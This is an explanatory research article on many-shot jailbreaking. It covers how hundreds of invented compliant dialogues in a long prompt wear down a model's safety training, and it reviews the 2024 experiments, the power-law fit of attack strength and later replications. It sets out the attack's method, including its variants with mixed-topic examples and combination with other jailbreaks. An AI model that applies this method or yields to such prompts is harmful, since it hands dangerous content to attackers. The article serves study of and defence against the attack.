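# Many-shot jailbreaking and attack strength that grows with context length

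## The attack and why jailbreaks were expected to fade

Many-shot jailbreaking gets a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker writes many invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, adds a real request at the end, and sends the whole text as a single message. The model usually still refuses after a handful of invented conversations, but often complies after hundreds. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and outside collaborators published the method in April 2024 and found that its strength grows smoothly and predictably with the number of conversations.

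In a harmless version of the attack, someone writes a prompt containing two hundred short exchanges. In each one, a user politely asks a question, such as what the capital of Portugal is or how to remove a coffee stain, and the assistant replies with an insult. The prompt ends with a real question, for example how long to boil an egg. The model has been trained to be courteous, and nothing in the prompt instructs it to stop, but after enough rude examples it tends to follow the pattern and answer rudely. Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran a test much like this one, alongside tests with dangerous requests, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper that introduced the attack.

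A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a response its safety training taught it to withhold. Most jailbreaks in circulation before 2024 relied on a framing trick, such as a bedtime story, a made-up "developer mode" or a request written in code. Many-shot jailbreaking relies almost entirely on repetition, which works because of how a language model uses its prompt.

### What a model does with a prompt

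A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates how likely each possible next token is, writes one, and repeats. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The question, the earlier conversation and any attached documents must all fit inside it.

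Models trained this way turned out to have a useful ability that nobody had to build in separately. Show one a list of English sentences, each followed by its French translation, then an English sentence on its own, and it will supply the French. This is in-context learning: picking up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, sets it out formally. The prompt contains $K$ examples and a new input,

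$$(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_K, y_K), x$$

and the model has to work out from the examples an approximation $\hat{f}$ of the rule $f$ that turns each $x_i$ into its $y_i$, then write $\hat{y} = \hat{f}(x)$. Each example is a shot, hence "few-shot" for a small $K$ and "many-shot" for a large one. In the translation case the $x_i$ are English and the $y_i$ French. In the attack the $x_i$ are harmful requests, the $y_i$ are compliant answers, and the rule to be worked out is simply "answer whatever the user asks". The formula is the same in both cases, which is a large part of the difficulty.

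Developers add safety training after a model has learned to predict text, because at that point it has no tendency to refuse anything. Millière points out that if such a model is given the title of a manual for making something lethal, the most likely continuation is the manual itself. Developers address this partly through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on written examples of good answers, including refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Both methods change the model's weights, so their effects persist across conversations, whereas anything the model learns in context is lost once the prompt is removed.

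A model receives a chat as a single long text, in which role tags mark which parts came from the user and which from the assistant. In the standard form of many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes both sides of the conversation and puts the assistant's tag on the invented answers. Consumer chat sites add the tags themselves, so users can't insert a made-up history. Anil and colleagues note that the standard form therefore requires API access, the direct connection that software developers use to send text to a model.

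### From a few examples to hundreds

The idea of misleading a model with examples predates long prompts. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Naik and colleagues, 2023), first posted in May of that year, sorted known jailbreaks by the feature of language each one exploits. Its categories ranged from respelled words to role-play and included "few-shot hacking", in which the attacker supplies several misleading examples to change what the task means. Their example was a sentiment classifier, a program that labels sentences as positive or negative, which was given examples with reversed labels. This is quite different from extracting dangerous instructions, but Rao and colleagues used "jailbreak" broadly, for any malicious text meant to pull a model away from its developer's intent. Under that definition, a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translation tool to produce Hindi has jailbroken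 it.

Later in 2023, another group applied the method to models with safety training, under the name "In-Context Attack". They reported that a few demonstrations of harmful answers made these models more likely to answer a new harmful request. Anil and colleagues credit both predecessors and describe their own attack as the same method with far more examples. The number of examples matters, because five had no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model at the time of the experiments. Anil and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training was already enough to deal with the short version. Anyone who had tested the attack only in a short prompt, on a model like that one, could reasonably have considered the problem solved.

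Context windows grew much longer during 2023 and early 2024. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By November, when Millière was writing, GPT-4 accepted up to 32,000 and Claude 2 up to 100,000. Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, and its article *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), published the next day, presented the long window as one of the model's innovations. Anil and colleagues put the longest windows at 10 million tokens, citing Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), more cautiously gives "1,000,000 tokens or more".

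Longer context windows let an attacker fit many more dialogues into a prompt. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for dangerous requests came to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts held 256 dialogues, the largest number that Anthropic mentions, each dialogue took about 270 tokens. At that size, a window of 4,000 tokens holds perhaps fifteen dialogues, Claude 2's window of 100,000 tokens holds more than 350, and a window of a million tokens holds well over three thousand.

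Context windows of about a million tokens are now standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of which can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives 1 million for a model released in September 2026, and according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 offer the same to paying chat users. Google's *Long context* guide says many Gemini models have windows of a million tokens or more. The top advertised size has not grown much since early 2024, but a million tokens was a novelty then, and several companies now offer it in their ordinary products. That is many times the number of tokens the original attack used.

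Anthropic announced the finding on 2 April 2024, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at the end of that year. Before going public, the researchers held what Anil and colleagues call a responsible disclosure meeting, where they told other model developers about the attack and the countermeasures they had tried. Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing openly. The attack was so simple, and long context windows were getting so much attention, that someone else would probably find it soon if they had not already. Wider knowledge would speed up a fix. Anthropic also judged that the models of the time could not yet cause truly catastrophic harm, so it was better to deal with the problem before later models could. By the time it published, the company had also put some countermeasures in place on its own systems.

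Another lesson Anil and colleagues drew for developers is that lengthening the context window, which looked like a clear improvement to the product, opened a line of attack that nobody had checked for before release.

### The case for expecting jailbreaks to fade

Many-shot jailbreaking has drawn more interest than one more exploit normally would because it bears on the hopeful view that jailbreaks are an early problem that will become rarer as language models grow. The argument for that view has three parts, each of them plausible.

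Jailbreaks were expected to fade for three reasons. The first is that larger models are better at working out what a user wants, so they ought to be better at noticing when the user wants something harmful. A jailbreak that hides a dangerous request inside a story about somebody's grandmother works only if the model fails to recognise the story's purpose. The second is that safety training tends to increase with each generation of models, as developers collect more examples of bad requests and more human judgements about them. Millière, who is no optimist, grants that this training works well in ordinary use and that chatbots which have had it rarely produce clearly harmful answers. The third is that developers can fix the weaknesses people find. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat told a *New York Times* journalist during a two-hour conversation that it loved him and would like to be human.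 Microsoft changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before whatever the user types, and by Millière's account the chatbot's behaviour became much more acceptable.

Better understanding also makes some attacks possible. A request in code can work only on a model that can read the code, and Rao and colleagues list encoded requests among the common techniques. The argument from patching depends on vulnerabilities being separate from one another and from whatever makes the model useful, so that a developer can fix them one at a time without making the model much less useful. If that is right, jailbreaks should gradually run out, but there is no reason to expect this if the vulnerabilities come from an ability that developers want to keep and improve.

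The experimental evidence available in 2023 could not settle the question. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested the automated methods then used to search for text that would make a model misbehave. Even the best methods failed in cases built to guarantee that such text existed. A model's resistance to them was therefore weak evidence of robustness, because a fragile model would have resisted them too. The paper left open how robust safety training was and conjectured that stronger attacks on text-only models would succeed.

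### Millière's argument that the ability is the weakness

About five months before the many-shot result became public, Millière gave a reason to expect jailbreaks to persist. He argued that in-context learning makes language models both adaptable and open to attack, and that developers cannot easily keep the adaptability without the vulnerability.

Millière starts from research on what happens inside a model when it learns from a prompt. Several groups had found evidence that this process resembles ordinary training on a small scale, with the model in effect constructing a learning problem from the examples and improving its solution with each one. If so, a prompt full of examples acts like temporary fine-tuning, and real fine-tuning easily undoes safety training. Millière cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs was enough to make a model give harmful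 answers in over 99% of later tests. He also cites evidence that fine-tuning does not erase what a model learned earlier, but only changes which task the model infers it should perform. A prompt with the right examples might then switch it back to an earlier task.

Developers can use a longer context window to give the model more detailed safety instructions, but an attacker can use it to supply more examples. If examples work like training steps, more of them should do more damage. On this account, better safety training only means that the attacker needs a longer prompt. Millière finds "no compelling evidence" for the hope that the link between learning in context and being vulnerable might break once models pass a certain size.

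This was a good forecast, and Anil and colleagues refer readers to it in their appendix, saying that their own view of the risks overlaps with it heavily. The argument has gaps. Most of the work comparing in-context learning to training used toy models and simplifying assumptions, as Millière acknowledges, and he reasons only by analogy that a prompt can do what fine-tuning can. His account of jailbreaks that contain no examples, such as role-play, is even more speculative. He suggests that describing a character can quickly switch the model to a different internal goal. More important for what follows, his reply to the hope about size relies on the growth of context windows. Windows and models have tended to grow together, but a company can lengthen the window of a small model. Millière offers little direct evidence on whether a model with more weights is easier or harder to jailbreak with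 the same prompt.

"Scale makes it worse" can refer to three claims that need different evidence. The first is that longer context windows allow stronger attacks. This is true only if extra examples keep helping the attacker well past the first few dozen, whatever the size of the model. The second is that larger models learn the bad pattern faster. Testing this requires giving the same examples to models of different sizes and comparing how quickly harmful answers become likely. The third is that safety training forces the attacker to supply more examples but does not stop the attack from succeeding once there are enough of them.

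Any of these could hold without the others. A large model might learn from examples faster than a small one and still be harder to jailbreak, if its safety training made harmful answers so unlikely that it took more examples to produce one. An effect that safety training never removes might still be of little use to attackers, if it required more examples than any context window could hold. How much of the hopeful view is right therefore depends on how unlikely a harmful answer is before the first example, how much each further example changes that, and how many examples fit in the window.

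## The 2024 experiments on harmful requests

Claude 2.0 answered about 1% or less of harmful requests when the prompt contained eight invented dialogues. With 205 dialogues, it answered more than half of the requests in three of the four categories of harm that Anil and colleagues tested, and 39% in the fourth. These results are the main evidence that the attack can extract dangerous material, and nearly all of that evidence comes from Claude 2.0. The researchers also attacked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, but only with yes-or-no questions about personality.

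### The test sets and the judge

Anil and colleagues wrote the invented dialogues with an internal Anthropic language model that follows instructions but was never trained to refuse. They then ran the attack on three sets of questions.

The most important set consists of harmful requests, about 10,000 of which the same internal model wrote from descriptions of what the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid. There were roughly 2,500 in each of four categories. The researchers removed duplicates and read 200 questions from each category to check that a direct answer would be harmful. In the results, the categories are violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The description of how the researchers built the set has "abusive or fraudulent content" instead of discrimination, so it is a little unclear what that category contains.

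The researchers took the personality questions from a public collection that tests for psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, a desire to acquire resources, and the belief that the ends justify the means. The model answers yes or no, and an answer that fits the trait counts as harmful. The last set contains 568 ordinary questions on subjects such as cooking or buying a guitar, and an insulting response counts as harmful.

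Claude 2.0 was also the judge. For the harmful requests, the researchers gave it about a dozen labelled examples and asked it to classify each answer as either a refusal or pushback, or as potentially harmful. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled answers. For the insults, they asked it whether a text contained anything rude, mean or irreverent. The results provide a rough check on this self-grading, which might seem dubious. When the prompt held only one example, the judge classified no more than two answers in 256 as harmful in any category, so it can't have been misclassifying many refusals as compliance.

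The researchers varied the number of examples in each prompt but kept the final questions the same, and they made the shorter prompts by cutting examples from the longer ones. Any rise in the attack's success therefore comes from the added examples, not from easier questions.

### Harmful requests to Claude 2.0

These are the shares of requests, in per cent, that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully at selected prompt lengths.

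| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The attack's success rates begin to rise between 8 and 32 examples, depending on the category. By 64 examples, the attack works on about a third of requests in every category except violence.

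Anil and colleagues report no plateau, even with their longest prompts. Three of the categories fit that, with rates rising by between 10 and 21 percentage points from 128 to 205 examples. Discrimination fits less well, because its rate nearly doubled between 64 and 128 examples and then rose by only three points. It may have been levelling off at around two-thirds.

Anil and colleagues also write, in the caption to their opening figure, that the attack "doesn't work at all with 5 shots" but "works consistently with 256 shots". The second claim is too strong for harmful requests. The published rates stop at 205 examples, where Claude 2.0 still refused about six in ten violent requests, and going up to 256 would hardly have closed that gap. In Anthropic's announcement, they write more carefully that beyond a certain number of dialogues, a harmful response becomes more likely as the number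 grows.

The paper gives no error bars. The researchers explain that they were describing trends, and that with a fixed computing budget it was more useful to show the same trend on several datasets than to measure one precisely. That is reasonable for the overall rise, which is far too large to be chance, but comparisons between categories need an estimate of the uncertainty. All the rates are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests one answer to each of 256 questions per category, although the paper mentions samples of 512. The 95% margin at the longest prompts would then be about six percentage points either way. So violent requests really were harder to jailbreak than the rest, but the gap between deception and discrimination at 205 examples could easily be chance.

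Models pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of a set of unchanged requests, with no jailbreak attached, from models that anyone can download. Half of the requests got at least one harmful answer by the stricter of the two scoring methods used in that experiment. The many-shot figures, including the 39% success rate, seem to count one answer per question. If so, they understate how often an attacker who can try repeatedly would eventually succeed.

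### Personality questions and insults

With more than 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave the malign answer to personality questions close to 100% of the time for all four supplementary traits, and all five models did so for psychopathy.

These success rates are the highest in the study but probably the least worrying. A model that answered yes or no at random would give the malign answer half the time, and an attacker learns nothing useful when a chatbot agrees that other people's feelings don't matter. The test is valuable because it covers models from four companies, which shows that the effect isn't specific to how Anthropic trained Claude.

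Even here, the five models do not provide equally strong evidence. Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited how many examples would fit, and Mistral 7B may have had little safety training to overcome. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of harmful requests, includes a version of Mistral 7B trained without specific safety measures. When asked directly, that version complied with 46% of the benchmark's standard requests, while Llama 2 70B complied with none. Google's models are missing because Google did not give outside users the word-by-word probabilities that the researchers needed for their other measurements.

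Insults were the easiest behaviour to elicit from Claude 2.0. The attack's success rate passed 50% at around 8 examples and 90% at 256. This makes the first half of that caption doubtful too, since an attack that succeeds half the time with 8 examples presumably sometimes works with 5.

The number of examples needed to reach a 50% success rate on this one model therefore ranged from about 8 for insults to about 128 for deceptive requests and more than 205 for violent ones. Because that range is at least 25-fold, the number of examples needed to jailbreak a model is meaningful only for a specified type of request. The obvious explanation is that safety training had worked harder against violence than against rudeness. However, the judges also differed, and a single rude remark is an easier standard to meet than an answer to a dangerous question. Success rates can't separate these explanations,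 and they reveal very little about short prompts, where almost every answer is a refusal. Partly for these reasons, the researchers also measured the probability of a harmful answer directly.

### Examples from a different topic

In the tests so far, the examples and the final request came from the same set of questions, which is the most favourable case for the attacker. Anil and colleagues point out that a real attacker may not have such closely matched examples. Someone who doesn't know how to make a biological weapon, for instance, cannot write two hundred good answers about biological weapons. If the attack needed examples of that kind, it would mostly give people information they already had.

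To test this, the researchers put deceptive requests at the end of prompts whose examples contained no deception. When all the examples came from the discrimination category, the attack failed. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with deceptive examples. The model seems to pick up a general rule from varied examples, such as "this assistant answers anything", but only a narrow rule from examples of one kind. The researchers propose that a long and varied enough prompt might be a "universal" jailbreak that would work on any request.

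The fuller results in the appendix of "Many-shot Jailbreaking" are less dramatic than those in the main text. When the researchers repeated the varied-examples test with each of the four categories as the target, the attack lost strength in most of them, although it kept improving as the number of examples increased. Deception, the category shown in the main text, was one of those where the attack worked better. The paper's required conference checklist lists the loss of strength as one of the attack's two most important limitations.

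The narrow examples may also have failed for another reason. The paper prints one sample answer from each category. The discriminatory one is an argument in prose, and the other three are numbered instructions. If the rest of the data looks like this, discriminatory examples differ from a deceptive request in both topic and the kind of answer called for, and either difference could explain why the attack failed. Anil and colleagues say that the same pattern held for most of the categories they tried, so the kind of answer is less likely to be the full explanation.

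So an attacker can probably get a model to discuss a subject the attacker has no examples of, but with a longer prompt or a lower success rate. Checking only for refusals doesn't show whether the answer is any good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested answer quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary questions in mathematics and biology, either through instructions or through further training, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Because the questions have known solutions, they could compare a jailbroken model's accuracy with its accuracy before it was made to refuse.

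Some attacks made the answers much less accurate. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, lowered accuracy on school-level maths problems by as much as 91%. Many-shot prompts of 50 to 200 examples left accuracy largely intact on the 70-billion-parameter model. On the 405-billion-parameter model, only many-shot jailbreaking and a simple baseline that tells the model to disregard the instruction to refuse preserved accuracy consistently. A likely reason is that many-shot jailbreaking leaves the question unchanged, whereas PAIR reframes it. Many-shot prompts still produced some wrong answers. In one case Nikolić and colleagues print, a model that had seen 100 examples worked through a problem in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

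In the same experiments, however, the many-shot attack got past the 70-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, even though only an instruction in the system prompt told the model to refuse. The examples in those prompts were on the forbidden topic, so a mismatch of topics didn't cause the low success rate. Someone trying to make a bioweapon would therefore seem to get honest answers when the attack works, but it usually failed on the closest available test.

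### The HarmBench replication

A separate part of the Anthropic-led team repeated the attack on *HarmBench* with its own code and slightly different methods. The benchmark's standard section has 200 harmful requests, covering cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, misinformation, other illegal activities and a general category. Its creators had already tried a range of attacks on many models, and Claude 2 was among the hardest to break. Asking it directly never worked, and the highest success rate they list against it on these requests is 2.0%, for PAIR and for TAP, a related method that searches a branching tree of rewritten requests.

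Many-shot jailbreaking with 128 examples succeeded on 31% of the requests. Combining the attack with other known jailbreaks generally made it stronger. Taking the examples from the same category as the request also helped, mainly when there were few examples. This agrees with the topic-mismatch results, which also showed that a close match is useful but not essential.

The gap between 31% and 2% is large enough to be meaningful even though the comparison was uneven. PAIR and TAP depend on a helper model to write their prompts. To save money, the HarmBench researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, instead of the closed models used in the original versions, and they acknowledge that this can weaken such attacks. The many-shot attack also started with far more material. The replication team built its prompts from harmful answers that other models had given to the benchmark's own requests,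 while PAIR starts with little more than the target request. However, PAIR can adjust its wording over many attempts, whereas the many-shot prompt is fixed in advance.

The HarmBench researchers couldn't switch off the filters on Anthropic's API, so they warn that their Claude figures don't measure the model alone. The replication used the same API, but it's unclear whether the same filters were running. If they were, they hindered all the attacks equally, and if they weren't, part of the 31% reflects an easier target.

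The scoring probably didn't favour the many-shot attack. The replication team used GPT-4 as the judge, with the same instructions as HarmBench's own trained judge. The two agreed on 91% of a large set of sample answers. Where they disagreed, GPT-4 was stricter in about three cases out of four, so HarmBench's judge might well have put the many-shot figure above 31%. The team adds that the attack did worst on kinds of request that were rare in the benchmark and therefore rare among the examples. A low score on cybercrime, for example, is therefore not evidence that the model was well defended there.

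Anil and colleagues call this an independent replication in a heading but "an unofficial attempt" in the text. It makes it much less likely that a coding error or a quirk of the in-house questions explains the main result. However, the people who ran it belonged to the same project and attacked the same model. Kim, Lee and colleagues later provided an outside test in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, using many-shot prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with varied contents.

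### What counts as a success

At 128 examples, the average success rate across the four categories of Anthropic's own questions was 46%, compared with 31% on HarmBench. The two tests defined success differently, so this gap does not by itself show that the HarmBench requests were harder. The judge for Anthropic's questions counted answers that were potentially harmful and were not refusals. Under HarmBench's rules, an attack succeeds only if the model does what was requested, which excludes vague or very short answers and those that merely discuss the subject.

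The definition of a successful attack can affect the measured success rate more than the attack itself does. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model assessed the content of the answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, compared the criteria in seven well-known jailbreak studies and found little agreement. Some studies counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and others counted answers that broke a particular company's usage policy. They propose counting only complete answers that serve the purpose of the original request.

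By that standard, the many-shot figures for Anthropic's questions are probably somewhat high, since a judge that checked mainly for refusals could count an evasive or useless answer as a success. The error is probably much smaller than in the translation case, because the judge read the answers instead of searching for keywords, its decisions matched those of human readers, and the attack still reached a 31% success rate under HarmBench's stricter rules. The increase in success rate from 8 to 205 examples is more reliable than any single figure, because the same judge scored the answers at both lengths.

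### An old model and private data

Outside researchers cannot rerun the main experiments exactly. The code, most of the data and several of the models belong to Anthropic, and its researchers answer "no" to the conference checklist's questions on reproducibility and open access. Outsiders can test the general claim by building their own prompts and attacking other models, but they cannot check how representative the 10,000 questions were or why violent requests were so much less effective than deceptive ones.

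The models are also long out of date. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and has released several generations since. More recent safety tests don't necessarily include the many-shot attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports on four families of attack and counts an attack as successful only when at least four of five judges call the answer harmful. A single persuasive message succeeded 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1. Those rates are low by the standards of 2023, but they did not fall steadily from one version to the next, so there is no simple way to use the Claude 2.0 figures to estimate how a current model would respond to a prompt with 205 examples.

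The standard attack required developer access, which kept out casual users. This was a much weaker barrier to anyone determined, because Anthropic and its competitors were selling that access. The researchers also say only that the attack would not work on chat sites "without bells and whistles", which leaves open whether a modified version would.

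## The power law in the number of examples

A test's success rate stays at zero while harmful answers are too rare to turn up, even if they are becoming more likely. Suppose eight examples make a harmful answer ten times as likely, raising its chance from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A test with 256 questions will almost certainly produce no harmful answers in either case.

Anil and colleagues therefore took a second measurement. They placed a harmful answer, prepared in advance, after the final question and read off how likely the model was to produce exactly that text. They report the result as a negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

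$$\text{NLL} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

Here $q_i$ and $a_i$ are the invented questions and answers, $q^*$ is the real question, $a^*$ is the prepared harmful answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts and final questions. A lower NLL means the answer is more likely. With natural logarithms, an answer the model is certain to give has an NLL of 0, an answer with a one in two chance has an NLL of 0.7, and an answer with a one in 10,000 chance has an NLL of 9.2. In the case above, NLL falls from 11.5 to 9.2 while the success rate stays at zero.

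The measurement also takes little compute. Each invented answer in a long prompt is a harmful answer that follows a shorter run of examples, so running the model once on a prompt with 100 examples gives 100 measurements, one for each length.

### The formula

On all three of their sets of questions, Anil and colleagues found that the average NLL fell along the same kind of curve as the number of examples $n$ increased:

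$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

This is a power law plus a constant. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. $C$ sets the height of the curve, and when $K$ is zero, it equals the NLL with one example. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the first term by $2^{-\alpha}$, which is about 0.71 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$. $K$ is the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds examples.

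If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \text{NLL}(n) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

which is the equation of a straight line, with $\log n$ across the page and $\log \text{NLL}$ up it. The slope is $-\alpha$ and the intercept is $\log C$. This is why the researchers plot their results on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. A straight line there is the signature of a power law, and a positive $K$ shows up as a line that bends and levels off.

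Strictly, the intercept measures how likely a harmful answer is when the prompt contains one example. Anil and colleagues loosely describe it as measuring this with no examples, but the formula goes to infinity at $n = 0$ and a logarithmic axis has no zero.

### NLL follows the power law but the success rate does not

The power law describes the NLL of the harmful answer, not how often the attack works. Converting each NLL into the probability of the harmful answer shows the difference for an invented yes-or-no question with $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$.

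| Examples | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 88% |

NLL halves from each row to the next, while the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found this S-shape when repeating the personality tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The probability of the malign answer rose sharply around the 50% mark and levelled off within 128 examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) builds an S-curve into its model of example-based jailbreaks on systems that read images as well as text.

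The two measures differ even more when averaged over many questions, because a very hard question adds a lot to the average NLL but almost nothing to the average success rate. If one question has a 90% chance of a harmful answer and another has a chance of one in 10,000, the average success rate is 45%. The average NLL is about 4.7, which for a single question would correspond to a success rate of less than 1%.

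The straight line that Anil and colleagues found in the average also need not describe any single question. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined a related case, in which an attacker repeats a jailbreak many times instead of adding examples to the prompt. For any one prompt, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. Averaging the success rates over all the prompts before taking the logarithm produced a power law, because a few prompts were extremely hard.

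### Why the exponent matters more than the intercept

The formula tells an attacker how many examples to use, and a defender how much a countermeasure is worth. Solving it for $n$ with $K = 0$ gives the number of examples that brings NLL down to a target $T$:

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{T}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For the invented question, reaching a target of 0.5 takes $(8/0.5)^{1/0.5} = 16^2 = 256$ examples. If the developer doubles $C$ to 16, which makes a harmful answer far less likely at the start, the attacker needs $32^2 = 1{,}024$ examples. If the developer instead keeps $C$ at 8 and halves $\alpha$ to 0.25, the attacker needs $16^4 = 65{,}536$.

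At about 270 tokens per example, 1,024 examples take up about 280,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token context window. The 65,536 examples would need nearly 18 million tokens.

Doubling $C$ always multiplies the number of examples by the same factor, $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 here. Halving $\alpha$ squares the number, so an attack that needed 4 examples would need 16, and one that needed 256 would need 65,536. As long as $\alpha$ is above zero and $K$ is below the target, some finite number of examples will reach the target whatever the value of $C$. This is why Anil and colleagues treat a higher intercept as a delay, and say that a lasting defence should either bring the exponent $\alpha$ close to zero or raise the floor $K$.

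The invented numbers favour their case, however. The factor $2^{1/\alpha}$ is very large when $\alpha$ is small. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling $C$ multiplies the required number of examples by 1,024. An attacker could then fill the context window long before making up for the higher intercept. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a deployed model with a limited window, but warn that adding a second jailbreak to the prompt can bring the intercept back down.

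### The same curve on harmless tasks

If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning put to a bad use, ordinary in-context learning should produce the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues tested this on six public sets of questions that have nothing to do with safety:

- LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning about short texts
- TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions
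- Winogrande, which asks which of two things an ambiguous word refers to
- TriviaQA, which is general knowledge
- CommonsenseQA, which is everyday reasoning
- CREAK, which asks whether claims about particular people and things are true

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" put growing numbers of solved questions in the prompt and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer to the next question. For all six question datasets, NLL plotted against the number of solved questions was roughly a straight line on log-log axes, as a power law would be.

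They call this "some evidence" that the two processes share a mechanism, which is about right. Anil and colleagues also hedge in Anthropic's announcement, writing that if in-context learning underlies the attack, it would be a good explanation for why the attack often works better on larger models. A shared mechanism would support Millière's argument that developers can't easily remove the weakness and keep the ability.

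The two sets of curves come from different versions of Claude 2.0. The researchers ran the harmless tasks on the base model, before safety training, and the attacks on the finished model. So the comparison shows that learning from examples follows a power law before safety training and that the attack follows one afterward, but it can't show that the same internal mechanism produces both.

Power laws are also common enough in language modelling that a match in shape is weak evidence by itself. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. They found that uncertainty about the next token fell as a power law in the length of the preceding text, with an exponent of about 0.33 for the stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia. The exponent for the stories was nearly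 the same across three model designs. They conclude that the exponent is a property of the text itself.

Their power law is in the number of tokens of continuous prose, while the attack's is in the number of separate question-and-answer pairs, so one doesn't simply explain the other. But it shows how two processes can follow similar curves without sharing a special circuit, because both predict language, which has certain statistics. Interfering with one process and seeing whether the other changes too would be better evidence of a shared mechanism.

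### What the NLL of a long answer measures

The answer to a yes-or-no question is essentially one token, so its NLL converts directly into a probability. On the personality questions, NLL also fell by several orders of magnitude as examples accumulated. A straight line over so wide a range is unlikely to be a coincidence, so these questions are the best evidence for the power law.

The curves for dangerous requests are harder to interpret. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL of every token in the prepared answer, which can be several paragraphs long, and for Claude 2.0 the totals lie between roughly 400 and 560. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about one in $10^{174}$, so in practice the model will never write that exact text. Yet with 64 examples it gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in three of the four categories. This is possible because a dangerous request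 has a vast number of possible harmful answers, and the NLL measures the probability of only one.

The total NLL also combines the model's willingness to answer with its ability to predict the wording. Suppose more examples raise the chance that the model starts to comply from one in a thousand to one in two. That would turn a failing attack into a successful one, but it would lower NLL by only about 6. The published curves fall by tens of points, so much of the fall probably comes from the model learning the style of the prepared answers, such as their length, their numbered steps and the habits of the single model that wrote them. This could also help explain why, as Anil and colleagues remark, the four categories have such similar exponents, even though their success rates differ so much.

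Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) measured NLL and success together in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, which makes their study a useful check, though Panickssery also worked on the original study. They repeated the attack on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples and again found a power law. They averaged NLL over the tokens of each answer rather than summing it. This makes long and short answers easier to compare but doesn't separate the model's willingness to answer from its choice of wording.

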